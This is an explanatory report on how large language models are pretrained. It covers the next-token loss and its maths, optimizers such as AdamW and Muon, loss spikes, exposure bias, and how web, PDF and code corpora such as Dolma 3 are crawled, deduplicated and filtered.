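# Next-token pretraining of large language models: data, cost and what models learn about the people who wrote the text

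## What a language model is and where pretraining comes in its making

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. Developers start with a neural network whose numbers are set at random and train it to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, a model gets most of its knowledge and general language ability at this stage.

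Take a reply on a car forum:

> Had the same droning on my 2009 Golf. Dealer wanted £1,400 for a gearbox, turned out to be a wheel bearing. Any decent independent will do it for

The text stops there, and the model has to assign probabilities to what could come next. Many continuations would be grammatical, such as *you*, *cash*, *under*, *about* or *£*. A price is most likely, because the reply is mostly about money, and it should be well below £1,400, because a bearing is a smaller job than a gearbox. How far below depends on facts that the reply doesn't state. The pound sign suggests that the writer is in Britain. The writer seems to be a car owner who isn't selling bearings, is talking to a stranger with the same fault, and is writing at some unknown date after 2009, which matters because garage prices change. A model that can infer some of this from two and a half sentences will put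 more probability on the right continuation than one that can't.

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, about four characters of English on average. Each model has a fixed list of tokens called its vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes $p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$, a probability for each token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To produce text, software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model's *parameters* are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them.

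A *base model* is a language model that has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. It continues documents, and sometimes the continuation answers a question. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*. The most likely continuation is her name, so the reader gets a fact. But the same kind of model may well produce nothing useful when politely asked to write a Python function, since many documents contain a request with no answer after it.

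The *speaker* of a text is the person it comes from, or the voice that person adopts. In the forum reply, the speaker is the Golf owner. In a novel, it may be a narrator whose opinions the novelist finds repellent.

### How the network computes and learns

Language models usually use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original base model, and adds a pattern that marks the token's position. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position use information from earlier ones. The network computes a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values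 at those positions in proportion to the weights. In the forum reply, the position after "do it for" can use information from "£1,400" and "bearing" in this way. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so the model cannot use the tokens it is being trained to predict. A small network then transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, a final transformation and a function called softmax turn the numbers at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the original English–German system. That system had two halves, one to process the source sentence and one to generate the translation. The GPT models and most of their successors use only the second half.

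A model's parameters start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. A procedure called gradient descent improves them. The model processes a batch of text, and software compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. A single number, the loss, measures the error and falls as the right tokens receive more probability. An algorithm called backpropagation works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and the software moves all the parameters slightly that way before the next batch. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka cautions that "teach" is only shorthand here, since the model gets no grammar lesson or table of facts and learns through a great many small adjustments. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model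 of 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which comes to somewhat under 700,000 updates.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and code for every step. The table covers the making of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from start to finish.

| Stage | What the model trains on | What the stage is for |
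|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | General command of language and broad knowledge |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens of selected text, with much maths, code and question answering | Strengthening chosen skills and preparing for the later stages |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | Raising the amount of text the model can take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000 |
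| Fine-tuning on examples | Requests paired with worked reasoning and answers | Getting the model to respond to a request instead of merely continuing it |
| Preference training | Pairs of responses, one better than the other | Making the better kind of response more probable |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at problems, with a score for each | Making high-scoring attempts more probable, above all in maths and code |

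Midtraining and long-context extension use the same objective as pretraining but different text. Ettinger and colleagues call the model that comes out of the first three stages the "base" model. Everything after that is post-training. Raschka describes post-training as changing how a model selects and presents abilities it already has, but adds that it can also teach the model narrow knowledge or skills.

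Developers also disagree about where one stage ends and the next begins. "Midtraining" is the most loosely defined term. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description of mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised data, that is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Developers also differ on which stage includes long-context extension. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, list it as part of midtraining, as do *K2-Horizon* and *ZGCM-1* (2026). K2-Horizon's maximum length rises from 32,000 tokens to 512,000 during about 1.9 trillion tokens of midtraining, and ZGCM-1's rises from 16,000 to 256,000 during about 600 billion. The *Solar Open 2 Technical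 Report* (2026) treats the extension as the last part of pretraining. Solar Open 2's developers also transplanted compatible parameters from the previous Solar model instead of starting from random numbers.

The definition of pretraining matters when comparing costs. Ettinger and colleagues separate pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension when they describe their recipe, but count all three as "pretraining" when they add up how long the work took. The difference is small for Olmo 3, whose two extra stages used about 300 billion tokens (the team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results), compared with 5.5 trillion in the main stage. It is larger for Solar Open 2, whose extra stages added 1.9 trillion tokens to a main stage of 10 trillion. The claim that pretraining is the most expensive stage is more likely to be true if the term includes these extra stages than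 if it covers only the first run, which starts from random numbers and uses the broad corpus.

### The units of computing

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and is the usual unit for the computation in a training run. A *GPU-hour* is the use of one graphics processor for one hour. Developers usually price runs in GPU-hours because they rent or budget for machines that way. Vaswani and colleagues trained the larger of their translation models for 3.5 days on eight processors, or 672 GPU-hours, and estimated that this took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

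Published GPU-hours are often worth checking, because they can be approximate. *EngGPT2* (2026), on an Italian open model, reports that midtraining took about seven days on 64 GPUs and estimates the total at 12,000 GPU-hours. Seven full days on 64 GPUs is 10,752 GPU-hours. The run may have taken closer to eight days, or the estimate may include some time outside it. The difference of about a tenth is harmless in most comparisons.

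Converting between FLOP and GPU-hours requires the *utilisation*, the share of a processor's peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves on the model's own computation. Processors spend a good part of any large run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Ettinger and colleagues report a utilisation of about 41% for their 32-billion-parameter model. At half that, the same computation would have taken twice the GPU-hours and cost about twice as much.

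### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT-3

People measured text by how well someone could predict it long before the transformer. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting spaces as letters. After each guess he told the person whether it was right, and gave the correct letter if it wasn't. In one passage of 129 letters, the person guessed 89 (69%) correctly. Most errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in several ways. In a second version, the person kept guessing each letter until it was right, and got 79 of 102 on the first try.

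Shannon measured how much information a letter of English carries in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space) were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers the figure to 4.03, and knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.32. Frequency tables for blocks longer than three letters did not exist, so for longer contexts he relied on human guesses. Given the 100 preceding letters, his subject guessed the next one correctly on the first attempt 80 times in 100. From the full record of guesses, Shannon calculated that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. He also argued that this record contains all the information in the passage, because an exact twin of the guesser, making the same guesses, could rebuild the text from it. Good prediction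 is therefore a way to compress text. Pretraining loss is the same kind of measurement, with a model predicting tokens instead of a person predicting letters.

These numbers are uncertain. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, point out that Shannon used a single subject, and Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error. The predictability of English also depends on who is writing and for what purpose. Shannon remarked that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry generally gave poorer scores than ordinary literary prose.

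Neural networks took over the guessing much later. In 2017, by CSET's account, OpenAI researchers trained a model to predict product reviews one character at a time and found that part of it had become very good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, though nobody had trained it for that. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first GPT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. It was then fine-tuned separately for each task and beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 datasets. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages, and it could attempt such tasks without any fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called it "chameleon-like" because its continuations took on the style and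 content of whatever text came before. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. On a set of trivia questions it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several. After training, the researchers found that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, but retraining the model cost too much to be feasible.

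The rest of this report first explains how such a run works, from the loss on a single token to the choice of corpus and model size, and then turns to cost. The fact that a run was too expensive to repeat in 2020 does not settle how the cost of pretraining now compares with that of the later stages, which Brown and colleagues left out. The example of the Golf owner also raises the question of why predicting the next token should teach a model anything about speakers, since nobody tells the model who wrote what during pretraining and the loss does not reward working it out.

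## Computing the next-token loss and updating the model

A pretraining run repeats the same update several hundred thousand times. Before the first update, the software has to turn raw text into inputs and correct answers.

### Cutting the text into inputs and targets

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. Developers choose the vocabulary before training starts, often reusing an existing one. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) describe replacing their old vocabulary with the one OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a trial with 1-billion-parameter models, the change raised the average score on one set of benchmark questions from 59.8 to 60.6. Olmo 3 uses the same tokenizer.

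The software then cuts the stream of tokens into windows, which are 8,192 tokens long for Olmo 3. It shifts each window one place to make the targets, so the labels come from the text itself. For a chunk of five tokens, $t_0$ to $t_4$, the model receives $t_0$ to $t_3$, and the targets are $t_1$ to $t_4$. The software compares the prediction at $t_0$ with $t_1$, the prediction at $t_1$ with $t_2$, and so on.

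Because the attention mask hides later positions, a single pass over the window can predict the next token at all 8,192 positions without using that token as input. Otherwise, the software would have to run the model on each prefix separately. One update of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 uses 1,024 windows, or 8,388,608 predictions. Generation can't make its predictions in a single pass this way, because the model can't condition on a token it hasn't produced yet.

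A window often contains several short documents, and developers have to decide whether positions in one document can attend to earlier documents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a mask that limits each position's attention to its own document. DeepSeek did not use this mask for the previous generation, DeepSeek-V3, so a position in a forum post could use information from an unrelated document earlier in the window.

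### The loss on a four-token sentence

The model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It involves no approximation, so a model that predicts next tokens implicitly assigns a probability to every possible text. The next-token loss is the average negative logarithm of the same factors:

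$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

This example uses the sentence "It was the bearing" and invented probabilities. A marker for the start of the document comes before the sentence so that the model predicts the first word too.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| was | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| the | 0.25 | 1.386 |
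| bearing | 0.01 | 4.605 |

Loss calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The four losses add up to 9.680 and average 2.420. The product of the four probabilities is 0.0000625, and its negative logarithm is also 9.680, so lowering the average loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole text.

Almost half of the total comes from *bearing*, which is hard to guess from only three preceding words. If the sentence came at the end of a forum thread about a droning Golf, a good model might give *bearing* a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token would drop from 4.605 to 0.693, and the average to 1.442. The logarithm also makes the loss large when the model is confident in the wrong token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in ten thousand, the loss on it is 9.2 nats, and the loss grows without limit as the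 probability approaches zero.

### From the loss to the parameters

The network's last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the correct token is $y$, the loss at that position is therefore $-z_y+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to a logit $z_i$ gives

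$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all the others. The gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome.

Suppose that at the last position of the example, the model gave a probability of 0.01 to *bearing*, the correct token, and 0.30 to *gearbox*. The gradient of the loss is then −0.99 on the logit for *bearing* and +0.30 on the logit for *gearbox*. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for *bearing* and lowers the one for *gearbox*. Tokens that the model already predicts well contribute very little to an update. If the model had given *bearing* 0.99, the gradient on its logit would have been only −0.01.

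Backpropagation starts from these differences and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to compute the derivative of the average loss with respect to every parameter. Because attention lets later positions use earlier ones, some of the gradient from *bearing* reaches the computation at *It*, *was* and *the*. Training therefore shapes the internal numbers at each position to help predict later tokens as well as the next one.

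### Why the loss can't reach zero

Many contexts have more than one reasonable continuation. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token in some context, meaning how often each token would follow it in text of the same kind, and let $q$ be the model's distribution. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i=\underbrace{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}_{\text{entropy of the text}}+\underbrace{\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}}_{\text{divergence of the model from the text}}$$

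Suppose that car owners finishing a certain sentence write *bearing* 60% of the time, *gearbox* 30% and *clutch* 10%. The entropy is 0.898 nats. A model that gives the three words 40%, 40% and 20% has an expected loss of 0.986 nats, so its divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0.088 nats, the only part of the loss that training can remove. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A model that gave *bearing* a probability of 100% would do worse, since its loss would be infinite the first time someone wrote either of the other words.

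The entropy depends on how much the model can take into account. A longer context usually lowers it, as Shannon found with letters, and so would knowing who the writer was. The floor applies only to text the model hasn't trained on, because a model that trains on the same passage many times can memorise it and predict it almost perfectly. Nobody can observe the true distribution for real text, so researchers can only estimate the floor, for instance from how loss falls as models grow.

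This is also why training losses on different corpora aren't comparable. Walsh and colleagues note that OLMo 2 had a higher training loss than its predecessor because they had changed the data. The finished 7-billion-parameter model still averaged 62.9 on their benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for the earlier model.

### Perplexity, bits per byte and compression

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss in nats. The example sentence has a perplexity of $e^{2.420}$, or about 11.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11.2 equally likely tokens. DeepSeek-V4 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over them would have a perplexity of 128,000 and a loss of 11.8 nats, which is roughly the loss of a network with random parameters at the start of training.

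Perplexity depends on the tokenizer. If a tokenizer splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so perplexity per token rises even if the model is equally good. *Bits per byte* avoids this problem by dividing the total loss, converted to bits, by the number of bytes in the text. "It was the bearing" is 18 bytes, including spaces. Its total loss of 9.680 nats is 13.97 bits, or 0.78 bits per byte.

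Ettinger and colleagues use bits per byte to make decisions with small models that mostly fail at maths and coding problems. Such a model may score no better than chance, but the probability it gives to the correct answer can still rise or fall. In one comparison, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Switching from the natural mix of web topics to a mix chosen for maths lowered the bits per byte of correct maths answers from 0.719 to 0.586.

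The measure is also a compression rate. Arithmetic coding can store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, with at most a couple of bits of overhead for the whole text. The recipient decodes the bits by running an identical model, which computes the same probabilities at each step. The model takes the place of the identical twin in Shannon's argument. The example sentence takes 144 bits when stored plainly and about 14 bits plus the overhead when stored using the model.

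The comparison slightly overstates how well the model compresses text, because the recipient also needs a copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. That is far too much for compressing one sentence, but small next to OLMo 2's pretraining corpus of about 22 terabytes.

### The optimizer and the learning rate

An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result. AdamW, long the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter: $m$, of its recent gradients, and $v$, of their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, it updates each parameter $\theta$ by

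$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives parameters with small gradients steps of roughly the same size as parameters with large ones. The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ is weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Even $\epsilon$ turned out to matter. When Walsh and colleagues lowered it from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$, the model took larger steps early on, its loss fell faster, and its gradients settled at a permanently lower size.

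Ettinger and colleagues used these settings for the main pretraining stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Window | 8,192 tokens |
| Batch | 1,024 windows, about 8.4 million tokens |
| Warm-up | 2,000 updates, starting from a learning rate of zero |
| Peak learning rate | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Decay | Half a cosine wave towards 10% of the peak, planned over 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped at 5.5 trillion |
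| Learning rate at the end | About 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 |

If the gradient, taken as one long vector, has a length above 1, gradient clipping scales it down to length 1 before the update, which limits the damage a single strange batch can do. The warm-up covers about 17 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the stage. It protects the model while its parameters are still random and AdamW's averages rest on very few batches. When Walsh and colleagues wanted an unstable run to experiment on, they got one mainly by shortening the warm-up.

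A developer who picks any sensible peak learning rate and lowers it properly at the end of training probably loses little. Walsh and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with peaks from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 30 × 10⁻⁴, and abandoned the highest rate because training became unstable during warm-up. Among the others, higher rates gave a lower loss at first, but lower rates overtook them later. The two lowest rates crossed well after 200 billion tokens, so a short trial would have favoured the wrong one. But when the team then reduced the learning rate to zero over another 50 or 100 billion tokens, all the runs ended with nearly the same loss. In a longer test, with 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of high-quality text, peaks of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴ led to benchmark averages of 73.8 and 73.9. The team didn't test the full range because of the cost, and the higher rate did score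 2.8 points better on a set of school maths problems.

### Loss spikes

The loss sometimes jumps suddenly during training, which is called a *loss spike*. The model may recover within a few hundred updates or never. Walsh and colleagues found that spikes became more frequent as models grew and often followed a jump in the size of the gradient. To compare remedies, they defined a spike score, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations away from the average of the previous 1,000.

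Some spikes came from the data. Batches where the loss jumped often contained long runs of the same few tokens, but these did not always cause a spike. The same sequence could cause one in a large model but not in a small one, or only with some orderings of the data. The team removed every document in which a phrase of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row, and excluded any remaining cases from the loss. This eliminated many of the spikes in gradient size but did not stop gradients from growing slowly over the run.

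To reduce spikes, the team also changed how the network's parameters were initialized. The earlier OLMo model had started its later layers with smaller random numbers. Drawing every parameter from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.02, cut the gradient's spike score from 0.40 to 0.03 in the deliberately unstable test run, but slightly slowed learning. The team also stopped applying weight decay to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, because decay had made them so small that they produced large gradients in the early layers.

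Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the next-token loss doesn't stop the logits from drifting upwards together until rounding errors cause problems. One remedy, called z-loss, adds a small multiple of $\ln^2 Z$ to the loss, where $Z$ is the sum in the softmax denominator. This keeps $Z$ close to 1.

Very large models bring further problems. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters in a design called a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 384 small networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to six of them, so the model uses only 49 billion parameters per token. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that when the loss spiked, going back to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only temporarily. DeepSeek's engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They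 capped those values, and whenever a spike appeared they switched for a while to choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. Training took about 20% longer while this mode was on, but it was on so rarely that it added a negligible amount to the total training time. The engineers say they don't fully understand why either remedy works.

### Muon and multi-token prediction

DeepSeek-V4 also replaced AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of its parameters. Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as a unit, while AdamW treats each parameter separately. Like AdamW, Muon keeps a running accumulation of past gradients, which forms a matrix $M$. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much. If $M$ has singular values of 10 and 0.1, an update proportional to $M$ moves the parameters a hundred times further in one direction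 than in the other. Muon replaces $M$ with a matrix that has the same directions but singular values all close to 1, so that rare directions get about as large a step as dominant ones.

Computing the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a short formula that changes each singular value $s$ to $as+bs^3+cs^5$. *DeepSeek-V4* gives two sets of coefficients. The first (3.4445, −4.7750, 2.0315) multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.4 on each pass, but it would turn a value of 1 into 0.70. After eight passes, the software switches to the second set (2, −1.5, 0.5), which leaves a value of 1 unchanged, and two more passes bring the values very close to 1.

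DeepSeek says it made the change for faster learning and better stability. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of open models for Portuguese, reports a small direct comparison between one model trained with AdamW alone and one trained with AdamW and Muon together, each on about 25 billion tokens. The gradient's size jumped less from step to step with the combination; a measure of these jumps was 0.077, compared with 0.191 for AdamW alone. This supports the claim about stability at a small scale, though it doesn't show that the finished model would be better. Both teams kept AdamW for the embeddings, but the later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a different rule for updating the embeddings and the output layer. This rule stores one running quantity per parameter instead of AdamW's two, and DeepSeek reports that it also worked better.

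Multi-token prediction adds a module that predicts the token after the next one. The software adds this module's loss to the usual next-token loss, with a smaller weight. After "turned out to be a wheel", the main model has to predict *bearing* and the extra module has to predict the full stop. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the extra loss a weight of 0.3 for most of the run and 0.1 once the learning rate starts to fall. DeepSeek kept the method unchanged from DeepSeek-V3, saying it had worked there, so the newer report adds no new evidence for it.

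### Training on other people's text and generating from one's own

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from a prefix taken from the corpus, an arrangement called *teacher forcing*. When it generates text, the prefix increasingly consists of its own output, a mismatch called *exposure bias*. A small mistake could put the model in a context unlike anything in its training data, where it would predict worse and make further mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that the error can grow faster than the length of the text, and that the model inevitably ends up hallucinating. A rough calculation makes the problem look severe, since a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake at each token would leave only 0.7% of 500-token texts intact.

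That calculation assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Training on true prefixes doesn't imply this, and the chain rule even offers some protection. The divergence between the true distribution over whole texts and the model's is exactly the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over true prefixes:

$$D(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,q_{\text{text}})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

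The right-hand side is the part of the loss that training can reduce. If it were zero, the model's generated text would have exactly the same distribution as real text. But it isn't zero, and it adds up over the tokens of a text. If $D$ is the total, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. At 0.088 nats per token, as in the example of the car owners, this limit passes 1 after about 23 tokens, so it places no constraint on longer texts.

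*DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure of excess error developed for smaller "student" models that learn to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher stands in for the true distribution because it can supply probabilities after any prefix, including a bad one. Researchers add up the student's divergence from the teacher while the student generates freely, then compare it with the total expected from the student's average error on the teacher's text. If the expected total over 100 tokens is 10 nats and the actual total is 15, the excess error is 50%.

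*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applies a similar comparison to a student model that handles both images and text. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, the gap between the two totals widened as the response got longer. This shows that the model does worse on its own prefixes, but it is weaker evidence for snowballing. Because the totals are cumulative, the gap would widen even if the model did worse by the same amount at every token. If errors were snowballing, the gap would widen at an increasing rate.

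For ordinary text, the evidence on exposure bias is mixed. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites a 2020 study that tied it to hallucination in machine translation and a 2019 study that questioned how large it is when a model writes freely. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites experiments suggesting that it may not matter much for text, but finds a considerable loss of quality when a model generates audio tokens. One plausible reason for the difference is that people writing on forums often misremember details, contradict themselves and post corrections, so the training text already includes many flawed prefixes.

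Scheduled sampling, introduced in 2015, addresses the mismatch directly by gradually replacing true tokens in the training prefixes with the model's own samples. But in pretraining, the model would have to generate those samples before training on them, which loses much of the advantage of predicting all positions in one pass. Developers can more easily address the mismatch after pretraining, on far less text. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, and in the last part of DeepSeek-V4's post-training, specialist models act as teachers and correct the main model on text it has generated.

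The objection is therefore fair when a base model has to write at length, and the model's loss on human text is a poor guide to how well it will do so. The objection is much weaker when the model only has to assign probabilities to human text, because the prefixes are then of the same kind as those it trained on.

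## Collecting and filtering trillions of tokens of text

Minimising the next-token loss makes a model match its training text, so choosing that text is a large part of designing the model. For Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues cleaned a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion from it.

| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Share of mix | Average uses of each pool token |
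|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages about maths | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

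The averages hide a wide range. The mix includes the best web pages several times and the worst ones not at all.

### Crawling the web and extracting the text

The web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of its crawls, up to the end of 2024, with 252.6 billion documents in total. Using an archive saves years of crawling, but the developer can only use pages that the archive's crawler visited. A company with its own crawler can also end up with a lopsided collection. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, when DeepSeek's engineers wanted pages with pictures, they found that their crawler was too biased towards text and restarted it from Common Crawl.

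A web page arrives as HTML, with menus, adverts and cookie notices around the part that somebody wrote. An extraction program tries to keep only that part. Dolma 3 uses Resiliparse, while FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, uses trafilatura. The model trains on menus if the extractor keeps too much, and comments, tables or formulas disappear if it keeps too little. Mathematical notation is easily damaged, so Ettinger and colleagues took arXiv papers in the original LaTeX and used a separate collection of maths pages that other researchers had reprocessed to preserve the notation.

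The team collected 238 million PDFs with its own crawler, which started from academic sites, obeyed site owners' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. A program called olmOCR turned the PDFs into running text. When olmOCR failed on a page, a simpler tool processed it instead, but the team dropped any document that needed the simpler tool for more than one page in 250.

Simple rules then removed most of the web documents. They filtered out pages from blocklisted addresses and documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too much internal repetition, or contained common spam phrases. Together with a test for English, these rules cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. Such rules are fast enough for billions of pages, and anyone can check what they do, but they can fail badly on text that their designers didn't have in mind. *Fanar* (2025),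 the report on an Arabic model, shows a high-quality Arabic article that failed a filter from C4, an older web corpus. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb's developers adopted all of C4's quality rules except the one that keeps only lines ending in a full stop or similar mark. That rule would delete a lot of poetry, lists and casual chat.

### Identifying the language and removing duplicates

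A small classifier scores how likely each document is to be English. FineWeb requires a score of at least 0.65, while some earlier corpora accepted 0.5. A low threshold lets in more text in other languages, and a high one removes English pages that contain foreign names or a second language.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured whose web pages filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the owners said about themselves, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. One language classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages were bilingual, but in others the classifiers mistook English for another language because the text contained names of products, people or places. Asian pages still scored lowest on every language classifier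 after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

Duplicates come next. The same site appears in crawl after crawl, and other sites copy its articles. Repeated text wastes computation and encourages the model to memorise. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates from their web text in three steps:

1. *Exact copies.* Comparing a hash of each document's text showed that 67% of the documents were copies, which left 12.8 billion.
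2. *Near-copies.* A method called MinHash found documents that differed only in details such as a header or footer. Removing them left 9.8 billion.
3. *Repeated passages.* The team looked for any stretch of 500 bytes or more that occurred more than once, and kept at least one occurrence. This removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

MinHash solves the problem that nobody can compare 12.8 billion documents pair by pair. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short phrases in two documents, their similarity is

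$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The method gives every possible phrase a random number and records the lowest number among each document's phrases. The probability that two documents have the same lowest number is $J$. Repeating this with different random numbers gives each document a short fingerprint, and software only has to compare documents whose fingerprints partly match.

FineWeb removed near-copies only within each crawl, so the same page can appear again from a later crawl. Dolma 3 removed them across all crawls, which lost some information about quality, because pages that many people copy tend to be slightly better than average. The Dolma 3 team accepted this loss because it planned to repeat good documents deliberately later.

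### Filtering for quality

Nobody can read 9.7 billion documents, so developers train a small classifier to judge quality from examples of good and ordinary text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the two sources of good text used for the classifier behind the open corpus DCLM. One is OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and responses for training assistants. The other is a set of questions and top-scoring answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Dolma 3's classifier uses both and adds two collections of chatbot conversations. Because these examples define quality, both classifiers favor pages that resemble clear answers to questions.

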